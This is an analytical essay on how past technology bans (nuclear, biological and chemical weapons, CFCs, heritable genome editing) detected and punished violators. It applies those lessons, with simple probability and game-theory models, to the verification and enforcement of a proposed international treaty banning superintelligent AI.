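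For the first two decades of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty, took advantage of this in the 1980s. At Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, inspectors regularly counted the declared fuel while Iraqi scientists worked on secret enrichment elsewhere on the site. The outside world learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991, when a defector described the enrichment machines and inspectors photographed lorries taking some of them away.

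In response, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors access to undeclared places at short notice. Most members have accepted it, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Iran had begun secret work on centrifuges in 1985, 17 years before an exiled opposition group revealed the country's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002.

IAEA inspectors did better in North Korea, where they began work in 1992. Within months, their samples showed that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Detection alone did not stop North Korea from building the bomb. The IAEA's board has found six members in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

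The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) remains in force, but its members agree on less and less. Their review conference of May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed over regional disputes. Six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Inspection has weakened too. After the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

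### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The final treaty banned members from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but gave no one the job of checking that they complied.

The Soviet Union decided to expand its germ weapons programme between 1969 and 1971, while diplomats were still discussing the treaty (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organization. They used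 genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or harder to treat. One project aimed to combine bacteria with viruses, so that antibiotics that killed the bacteria would release the viruses.

Sources disagree about how long the violation lasted, mainly because they count from different dates. Zilinskas gives more than 20 years, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* gives more than 15. Seventeen years passed between the treaty taking effect and President Boris Yeltsin's order to stop the programme in 1992.

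Foreign governments had one good clue, a 1979 accident at a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The plant released anthrax spores, which the wind carried over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. The United States demanded an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and without inspectors nobody could settle the matter. Independent researchers proved the cause only in the 1990s, when they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

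Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. The programme had tens of thousands of staff and had run for 14 years under the treaty before a senior insider told the West. Secrecy within the programme helped to hide it. At one virus institute with 4,200 employees, only about 30 were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons, though one former scientist thought that everyone there must have guessed.

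This is discouraging for any regime that relies on whistleblowers, though the Soviet Union was an unusually closed country.

It is still uncertain why the Soviet government did it. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who lobbied for the programme, seems to have wanted money for genetics, a field that Stalin's favourite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had ruined. Zilinskas repeats a remark, which may be apocryphal, in which Ovchinnikov says the party would not pay for ten new drugs and adds, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The military also had a reason to agree, because rivals who kept the treaty would have nothing to match the new weapons.

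Distrust also contributed. President Nixon gave up American germ weapons in 1969, and in 1972 a Soviet delegation visited a former weapons site that the United States was turning into a cancer laboratory. The head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial, and the KGB went on telling Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were cheating. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false hints of a secret American programme in the late 1960s. Nobody has shown that these hints influenced the Soviet decision. Still, a country that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat as well, and under this treaty an honest country had no way to prove it was complying.

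Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Later Russian governments have denied that an offensive programme ever existed, and the main military laboratories remain closed to outsiders. American officials say that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today. Negotiators spent six years on a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001 because it thought inspections would expose trade secrets without catching cheats. More than 180 countries belong to the convention, but it still has no inspectorate.

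### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified that all of them were destroyed. This is the largest arsenal any treaty has eliminated under international supervision. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon in July 2023.

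The inspectors could verify only what governments declared. For anything else, the treaty provides challenge inspections, which work as follows:

1. Any member that suspects another may ask for an inspection of any site in that country.
2. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only by a three-quarters majority.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and has no right to refuse them.
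4. It may negotiate over what they see, to protect unrelated secrets, but must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

Scher notes that no member has ever used this power, and suggests a similar one for inspecting AI research. There are several likely reasons it has gone unused. A state that makes an accusation may have to reveal how its spies learned of the site, and may face an accusation in return. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they have cleared it. Four or five days might also be long enough to remove a small laboratory, though chemical residues are hard to clean up completely.

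Syria tested the treaty most severely. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under pressure from the United States and Russia, the Syrian government joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By mid-2014 it had handed them over for destruction. OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration and spent the next decade asking about them. The organization's investigators concluded that Syrian forces attacked people with sarin and chlorine during that time. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

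Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let the inspectors search. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the inspectors found a large hidden store, which included rockets of the same type as those fired at Ghouta. *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (Arab News, 2026) reports that the OPCW disclosed the find on 26 May. Syria had joined the treaty and promised to declare everything more than twelve and a half years earlier.

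Syria has resumed destroying its chemical weapons. By September it had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In November it destroyed a first chemical missile while the OPCW verified the work, Shatta reported for the Syrian state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

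Small quantities are even harder to control. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. The poison fitted in a perfume bottle. British investigators blamed Russian military intelligence.

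### Gases that destroy the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful worldwide ban on an industrial product. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, because they destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals, and members agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Production of almost all CFCs was due to end worldwide by 2010.

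The treaty has no standing inspectorate, and governments report their own figures. But CFCs are unusually easy to monitor from a distance, because they spread through the whole atmosphere and have no important natural source. If B is the total amount of a gas in the air and τ is its average lifetime there, then

yearly emissions = yearly change in B + B/τ

The atmosphere holds roughly 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, which was used mainly in foam, and the gas stays there for about 52 years on average. Natural processes should therefore remove about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak.

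In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that yearly emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Neither leaks from old foam nor changes in air circulation could easily explain the rise, so the team suspected new production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. They preferred it because it was cheaper and made better foam.

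A year later another team traced the gas using measurements from South Korea and Japan. They compared each rise in concentration with the path of the wind, and found that eastern China was releasing about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained roughly half of the worldwide increase. Nobody could locate the rest, because large parts of the world had no measuring station close enough.

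The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 worldwide emissions had returned to about their earlier level. The violation had lasted five or six years before scientists reported it. The delay did little lasting harm, because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually and the layer can recover. The protocol remains in force, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

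### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. No worldwide treaty forbids it. But the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it.

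Despite the ban on starting pregnancies with edited embryos, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui began recruiting couples in March 2017 and edited their embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The work required only a small team, a fertility clinic and standard laboratory supplies, so satellites and air samplers could not have detected it. Several American scientists knew or suspected what he was planning, but none alerted the public. In November 2018 a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a Chinese register, and He Jiankui announced the births within hours.

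He Jiankui wanted to be famous for creating gene-edited babies. A scientist who wanted to keep the births secret might never have been caught, since edited children look like any others. China's 2003 rules prohibited the procedure but set no criminal penalty, so in December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos, but the taboo is weakening elsewhere. In 2025 American start-ups raised money to study embryo editing. Three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium that year.

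### Did Japan give up the gun?

People who believe a society can abandon a useful weapon often cite Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. The story comes from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. Perrin claimed that Japan had been making guns at least as good as Europe's but turned away from them after 1637 for more than 200 years, until American warships arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

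Since the 1980s, historians of Japan have rejected the claim that the country gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their evidence. The "sword hunt" of 1588 mainly aimed to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, they owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they owned more than 1,000, while the warriors there had 200. After a large uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back.

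Japan did give up using guns on people. The government threatened severe punishments for private violence, villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and lords and protesting peasants had an informal understanding that neither side would shoot the other. The shoguns also restricted manufacture. They licensed the gunsmiths at one of the main centres and paid them even when they had no orders, so that they would not make guns illegally to earn a living. Production had fallen sharply by 1700, and Japanese guns improved little.

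So Japan controlled use and manufacture, and this worked while the country was at peace and had no serious foreign rival. Other countries kept improving their weapons. When American ships came in 1853, Japan could not keep them out, and the shoguns lost power within 15 years. A restriction that one country adopts alone leaves it exposed to everyone else. A worldwide regime would have this problem only if somebody cheated.

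Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws instead to the American-led occupation after 1945. The police and foreign troops searched homes and collected about 396,000 rifles, 23,000 machine guns and 898,000 swords by the end of March 1946, though some people buried their weapons.

### How long cheats stayed hidden

The table measures each delay from the start of the violation or the date the ban began to apply, whichever was later.

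| Case | How visible | Reason to cheat | Monitoring | Main example and delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fairly: large plants, traces of material | Security | Inspectors, mostly at declared sites | Iran's enrichment, 17 years | Exiled opposition group |
| Biological weapons | Barely: resembles vaccine work | An advantage over states that had disarmed | None | Soviet programme, 14 years | Defector |
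| Chemical weapons | Moderately: bulky, but easy to store out of sight | Survival in a civil war | Inspectors, mostly at declared sites | Syria's hidden store, over 12 years | Inspectors, after the government fell |
| CFC-11 | Very: spreads through the atmosphere | Cheaper foam | Governments' own figures, scientists' air samples | Eastern China, 5–6 years | Air samples |
| Edited babies | Barely: an ordinary clinic | Fame | Hospital ethics committees | He Jiankui, 20 months | Reporter, then He himself |
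| Tokugawa guns | Fairly: villages kept registers | Low in peacetime | Licences | No general ban to break | Does not apply |

Official inspectors made the discovery in only one of these examples, Syria, and only after the government that had hidden the weapons fell. Inspectors also caught North Korea's false plutonium figures, which suggests that they are good at detecting lies about sites they can visit but much worse at finding sites they haven't been told about. The one success for technical monitoring came from scientists who were studying the atmosphere anyway.

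The delays for the three kinds of weapon average a little over 14 years. If secret programmes take 14 years on average to come to light, and the chance of exposure is the same every year, then the chance of exposing a project within t years is 1 − e^(−t/14). For a project that needs three years to succeed, this is only 19 per cent. To catch 95 per cent of such projects in time, a regime would have to cut the average delay to one year.

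The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts the years until there was strong evidence, and suspicion came much sooner. American officials suspected the Soviet Union within months of the Sverdlovsk accident, and the OPCW doubted Syria's declaration almost from the beginning. An inspectorate with the right to search on suspicion, and the willingness to use it, might have found strong evidence a decade sooner in both cases. Commercial satellites and software that can read millions of documents should also speed up detection.

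But acting on suspicion can lead to mistakes. In 2002 American and British intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, when it had almost none. Enforcers who act faster on weaker evidence will make that mistake more often.

### The missing cases

The record includes only violations that someone discovered, so it understates the average delay before discovery. Including programmes that are still secret would raise the average, but nobody knows how many there are. Even if the true average were 14 years and new programmes began at a steady rate, about 63 per cent of those begun in the last 14 years would still be secret. South Africa's bombs could easily have stayed secret too. Foreign governments had strong suspicions, but if the South African government had destroyed its records and said nothing, historians might still be arguing about whether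 the bombs existed.

Past bans also make countries look more willing to give up technologies than they are. Most successful bans covered technologies that their owners could do without. The United States renounced germ weapons when it already had thousands of nuclear ones. Chemical weapons are of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. Chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs, and couples who fear passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested instead of edited. Nobody has found evidence that any country has broken the 1967 treaty against stationing nuclear weapons in orbit, but missiles on land and in submarines do the same job more cheaply.

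Bans on weapons that armies badly wanted have done worse. In 1899 a conference at The Hague adopted a ban on shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany accepted the ban, but in April 1915 it released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the wording didn't cover, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. The same conference adopted a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons. When governments considered renewing that ban in 1907, aircraft looked more promising, and most of the leading military powers declined.

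Nuclear weapons are the exception, since nearly all countries have gone without weapons that many of them might have found useful. But the five states that had the bomb in 1970 kept it, and several others accepted American or Soviet protection instead. None of these cases is a precedent for a ban on superintelligent AI, which would require the leading countries to give up a technology that they expect to make them richer and safer.

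### A ban that must never fail

India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT took effect, an average of one country every 14 years. If new cases occurred at random at that rate, the chance of 50 years without one would be e^(−50/14), or about 3 per cent. It may be fairer to count only North Korea, because the other three had not joined the treaty when they built their bombs. One failure in 56 years gives about a 41 per cent chance of 50 years without another. These are rough figures from very few events, but they suggest that a regime would gain a lot by covering every country, and that universal membership would still not be enough.

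The world survived these failures because the damage from each was limited. The spread of nuclear weapons to more states is dangerous, but it has not so far ended civilization. A few years of illegal CFC emissions delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, and He Jiankui's experiment affected three children. None of these treaties had to prevent every violation, and their members could learn from violations and tighten the rules, as the IAEA did after Iraq's.

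Past bans have been better at reducing the number of countries or companies that make a technology than at stopping all of them. Far fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, and almost every factory stopped making CFCs. Cutting the number of attempts by 90 per cent would greatly reduce the risk if each attempt carried a small chance of disaster, but it might only postpone the disaster if the first success would be fatal.

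Early detection seems most likely when the banned activity releases something that crosses borders, such as a gas or the shock of an explosion, because other countries can measure it without permission. AI research releases nothing like this. Scher expects it to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes because it needs relatively few chips. A secret AI project could therefore resemble the Soviet laboratories more than the Chinese foam factories, and it would have to stay hidden only until it succeeded.

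## Who would make governments comply?

Detecting a violation early helps only if someone can then stop it. No police force has authority over states, and a government may have a strong reason to break a ban that it wants everyone else to keep. The table shows this incentive as a game between two states, using illustrative scores where higher is better.

| | B keeps the ban | B breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
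| **A keeps the ban** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A breaks the ban** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the ban, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the ban, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the ban whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a collective action problem because each gets 1 if both break the ban but 3 if both keep it.

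Enforcement lowers the average score for cheating. Suppose the enforcers catch a cheating state with probability p and impose a penalty of F points. Cheating on a state that keeps the ban is then worth 4 − pF points on average, so it is no longer the better choice once pF exceeds 1. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the penalty must exceed 5 points, which is more than the state could have gained by cheating.

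The scores also depend on what a government believes about the technology. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat on an AI ban illusory, because they expect a race to superintelligence to ruin everyone. Suppose a government thinks cheating has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, which scores −10, and otherwise scores 4. Cheating then scores 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q, on average. This is less than the 3 points for keeping the ban when q exceeds 1/14, or about 7 per cent. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent would keep the ban without enforcement, while one that put it at 2 per cent would cheat. But even the worried government may join the race if it thinks a rival is already building the technology, because its restraint would no longer prevent the catastrophe.

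A ban is harder to maintain when more states have to comply, since a single defector may be able to undo it. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping a ban for a decade, the chance that they all did would be 0.99^193, or about 14 per cent. If only ten states were capable of making the technology, the chance would be about 90 per cent. For AI, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint American and Chinese halt, without enforcement in other countries, might delay progress by a couple of years.

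### A government over governments

Citizens keep the law partly because a government can punish them, so some thinkers have wanted a government over states too. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer, proposed that Europe's princes form a permanent alliance and jointly attack any member that defied its decisions. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational. But he believed that only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might immediately do more harm than the alliance would prevent for ages to come.

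In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a world monarchy would be a "soulless despotism" that finally collapsed into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states, although Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, questions the standard view that Kant rejected a world federation even as an ideal. The American philosopher John Rawls agreed with Kant in 1999 and expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions kept fighting for their freedom.

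A despotism might enforce a ban very well, but its people would suffer terribly. In a civil war, the rebels would have strong reason to build the banned weapon, and the government might lose control of the laboratories that could make it.

Size alone does not seem to produce despotism. India is a democracy of more than 1.4 billion people, more than the whole world's population in Kant's day. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr's objection seems better. He argued that a world government would need authoritarian methods if people set it up before they felt they belonged to one community.

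The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable. In his view, states, like people, struggle for recognition from one another, and increasingly destructive weapons make that struggle too dangerous to pursue through war. He expects that states will eventually settle their conflicts peacefully, jointly protect any member that is attacked, and accept a common authority that makes binding decisions about the use of force. This would not require a single army or leader. Wendt thinks powerful states will resist longest, but will find it harder to ignore everyone else as the means of violence spread to actors such as North Korea and al-Qaeda.

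Even if this is right, it is little help to a regime that has to start work within a few years. It is also an odd basis for a ban, because the pressure towards a world state comes largely from the spread of weapons, which the ban is meant to stop.

Wendt drew on earlier work by Daniel Deudney, who had argued that nuclear weapons leave states as vulnerable as individuals with no government to protect them. But Deudney considers a world state impractical and instead wants states to bind one another, with nobody ruling from above. START I, the American and Soviet agreement to cut long-range nuclear weapons, worked somewhat like this. The two countries inspected each other's bases hundreds of times in the first few years. Such a system avoids Kant's despot, but it is weakest when one party no longer wants to be bound.

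### One dominant power

A state much stronger than all the others could impose a ban. Bostrom's remark that one superpower would be enough in an emergency is true almost by definition, since he assumes the superpower is strong enough to succeed. It is harder to say when any country would be that strong.

The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. According to *The Manhattan Project*, its leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, expected in September 1944 that other countries would catch up within three or four years, which was about right. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued at the time that the West should use its advantage to make the Soviet Union accept international control, by threatening war if necessary. The American government never tried this, and with only around ten bombs in 1946, it might well have failed.

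No state today could be confident of disarming Russia, China or the United States before they could fire back. A country that built superintelligent AI first might gain that ability, but building it would violate an AI ban.

### The Baruch Plan

Instead of threatening the Soviet Union, the United States offered to give up its bombs. The offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, with tougher provisions on punishment. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority, which would:

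- own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control;
- inspect and license all other atomic work, such as small research reactors;
- have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognize misuse;
- spread its dangerous plants and its stockpiles around the world.

This would have made inspection much simpler. Inspectors today have to work out whether an enrichment plant is making fuel or preparing for a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, only the Authority could lawfully run such a plant, so inspectors who found another one would not have to argue about its purpose.

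Baruch thought punishment was the central issue. He wanted penalties for five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block a punishment, and he wanted to suspend this power in atomic cases. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving too little time for long debates.

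The plan would take effect in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its remaining secrets only as the system of control came into operation.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" and require the destruction of existing ones. Gromyko's draft allowed three months for the destruction but did not provide for inspectors. A United Nations record of a later debate includes the objection that a prohibition without effective enforcement was not enough.

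The Soviet government and its allies had two main objections to Baruch's plan. One was the loss of the veto, which Gromyko said would violate the Charter. The veto mattered in practice because the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. Even friendly delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *international faces to the sun*. The other objection was to the order of events. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that the plan "postponed everything essential", because the bomb would disappear only after a long series of difficult conditions had been met. In another United Nations debate, a critic said that the Americans meant to keep their bombs and remain free to use them. The United States probably added to this distrust by testing an atomic bomb in the Pacific less than three weeks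 after Baruch's speech.

The quarrel over timing follows from the payoff table. Each government's proposal left the other at risk of scoring 0 if the process broke down halfway. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether anyone was secretly building more. Smaller steps might have reduced the risk, but the American lead was so large that almost any halfway point would have favoured one side.

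On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *New York Herald Tribune*). The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union used its veto in June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The veto clause was probably less important than the argument over it made it seem, because the Authority had no army that could defeat the Soviet Union. Punishing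 a great power would have meant a world war with or without a veto.

### A coalition led by two powers

Unlike Baruch, Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, in their case on AI, that would give its two strongest members a veto over almost everything. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could act only if its members agreed. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

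A suspected violation would lead through these steps:

1. Any member may complain about another, which has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. The council may order a challenge inspection, and the accused country must let inspectors into the site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
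4. Members can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort they can take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging the project through its computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres.

The last step, an attack, would require credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligent AI or was about to start. A single member could decide to attack, and the council would judge afterwards whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

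That promise is of limited use because the country under attack may never have signed the treaty. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far the article allows a country to strike first. Many would doubt that training an AI model is an armed attack.

The coalition would also reward members with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries outside would get no advanced chips. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other countries. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which China claims as its own territory, could take part without formally signing. It already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

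A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Its former partners could still attack it if it then tried to build superintelligent AI. These terms are far stricter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a member can leave after 90 days' notice.

Enforcement could easily come too late. The treaty lets people keep existing chips for permitted work, so a government that seized the monitored data centres in its country might need little time to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them, after which a government that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They rejected the idea because it would also end safe uses of AI, a decision that makes the treaty easier for governments to sign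 but harder to enforce.

The veto has a similar effect. Neither founder could turn the council against the other, so both might join, whereas the Soviet Union refused to in 1946. But a challenge inspection needs the consent of both, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the treaty's formal procedures would work only against other countries. If China suspected a secret American project and the United States blocked an inspection, China could only rely on its own spies, leave the treaty or attack.

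### What force achieved in Iraq and Iran

Iraq and Iran are both much weaker than a superpower, so a ban should be easier to enforce against them. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor. Historians still argue about whether the attack delayed or hastened Iraq's progress towards a bomb, because Iraq then put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret.

Inspectors had much more success after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and kept economic sanctions in place. Iraq lied to the inspectors and obstructed them, but the inspections and sanctions still removed nearly everything that mattered. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to punish the obstruction (Operation Desert Fox). UNSCOM's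 inspectors left just before the bombing began, and Iraq let no weapons inspectors back for almost four years. By then nobody could show that the weapons were gone. American and British forces invaded in 2003, partly to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had, and the war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 civilians.

Iran has faced nearly every enforcement step in the draft AI treaty. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions several times, and lifted most of them after Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit. The United States and Israel had reportedly also tried sabotage, using a computer program called Stuxnet that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and nine days later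 American aircraft bombed them too, partly to disable the underground enrichment plant at Fordow.

Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the plants they bombed, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025, and by mid-November 2026 Iran had still not let anyone inspect it. Inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites either. The IAEA still could not establish how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, what form it was in or where it was, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

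The attacks did not settle the matter either. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a second war broke out on 28 February 2026, a little over eight months after the first began, and that nuclear sites were hit again. In the three months before the agency's November meeting that year, inspectors visited only one place in Iran, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

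Western governments blame Iran for this, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, calls access a legal obligation. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), which carries the Iranian state's account, reports the reply of Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, that this was blaming the victim for what the aggressor had done. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also gave two more specific reasons, its security and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. Both matter for the draft AI treaty, which relies on inspectors, informers and the threat of bombing together. A government that expects bombing may fear that inspectors' maps will be used to choose targets, and may regard rewards for informers as payment for espionage.

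In both countries, force destroyed known sites but made unknown ones harder to find. That may be a good trade when rebuilding takes many years and enforcers can bomb again if necessary, but it is a bad one when the remaining material is small and easy to hide. A strike on a data centre would destroy expensive chips, but the researchers' knowledge would survive, and so might copies of the model on a portable drive elsewhere.

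### A violator too strong to punish

North Korea shows how little power a state needs to deter enforcement. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea kept building bombs. Even before that test, attacking North Korea would have been extremely dangerous because its artillery could hit Seoul.

When a great power breaks a treaty, the usual punishment is that the other side stops keeping it. The United States accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, and withdrew in 2019. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either, and both countries are now free to build the missiles.

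The threat of retaliation in kind can sustain a ban if the game continues. Suppose two states play the game in the payoff table every year, and each will cheat for ever if the other cheats once. Let d be the chance each year that the game goes on to another round. A state that always keeps the ban expects 3/(1 − d) points in total. A state that cheats gets 4 points at once and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the ban is at least as good when d is 1/3 or more. Ordinary arms control easily meets this condition, because neither side can win everything with one extra missile. But if a cheat could gain lasting supremacy within a year, there might be no next round in which to retaliate, and d would be close to zero.

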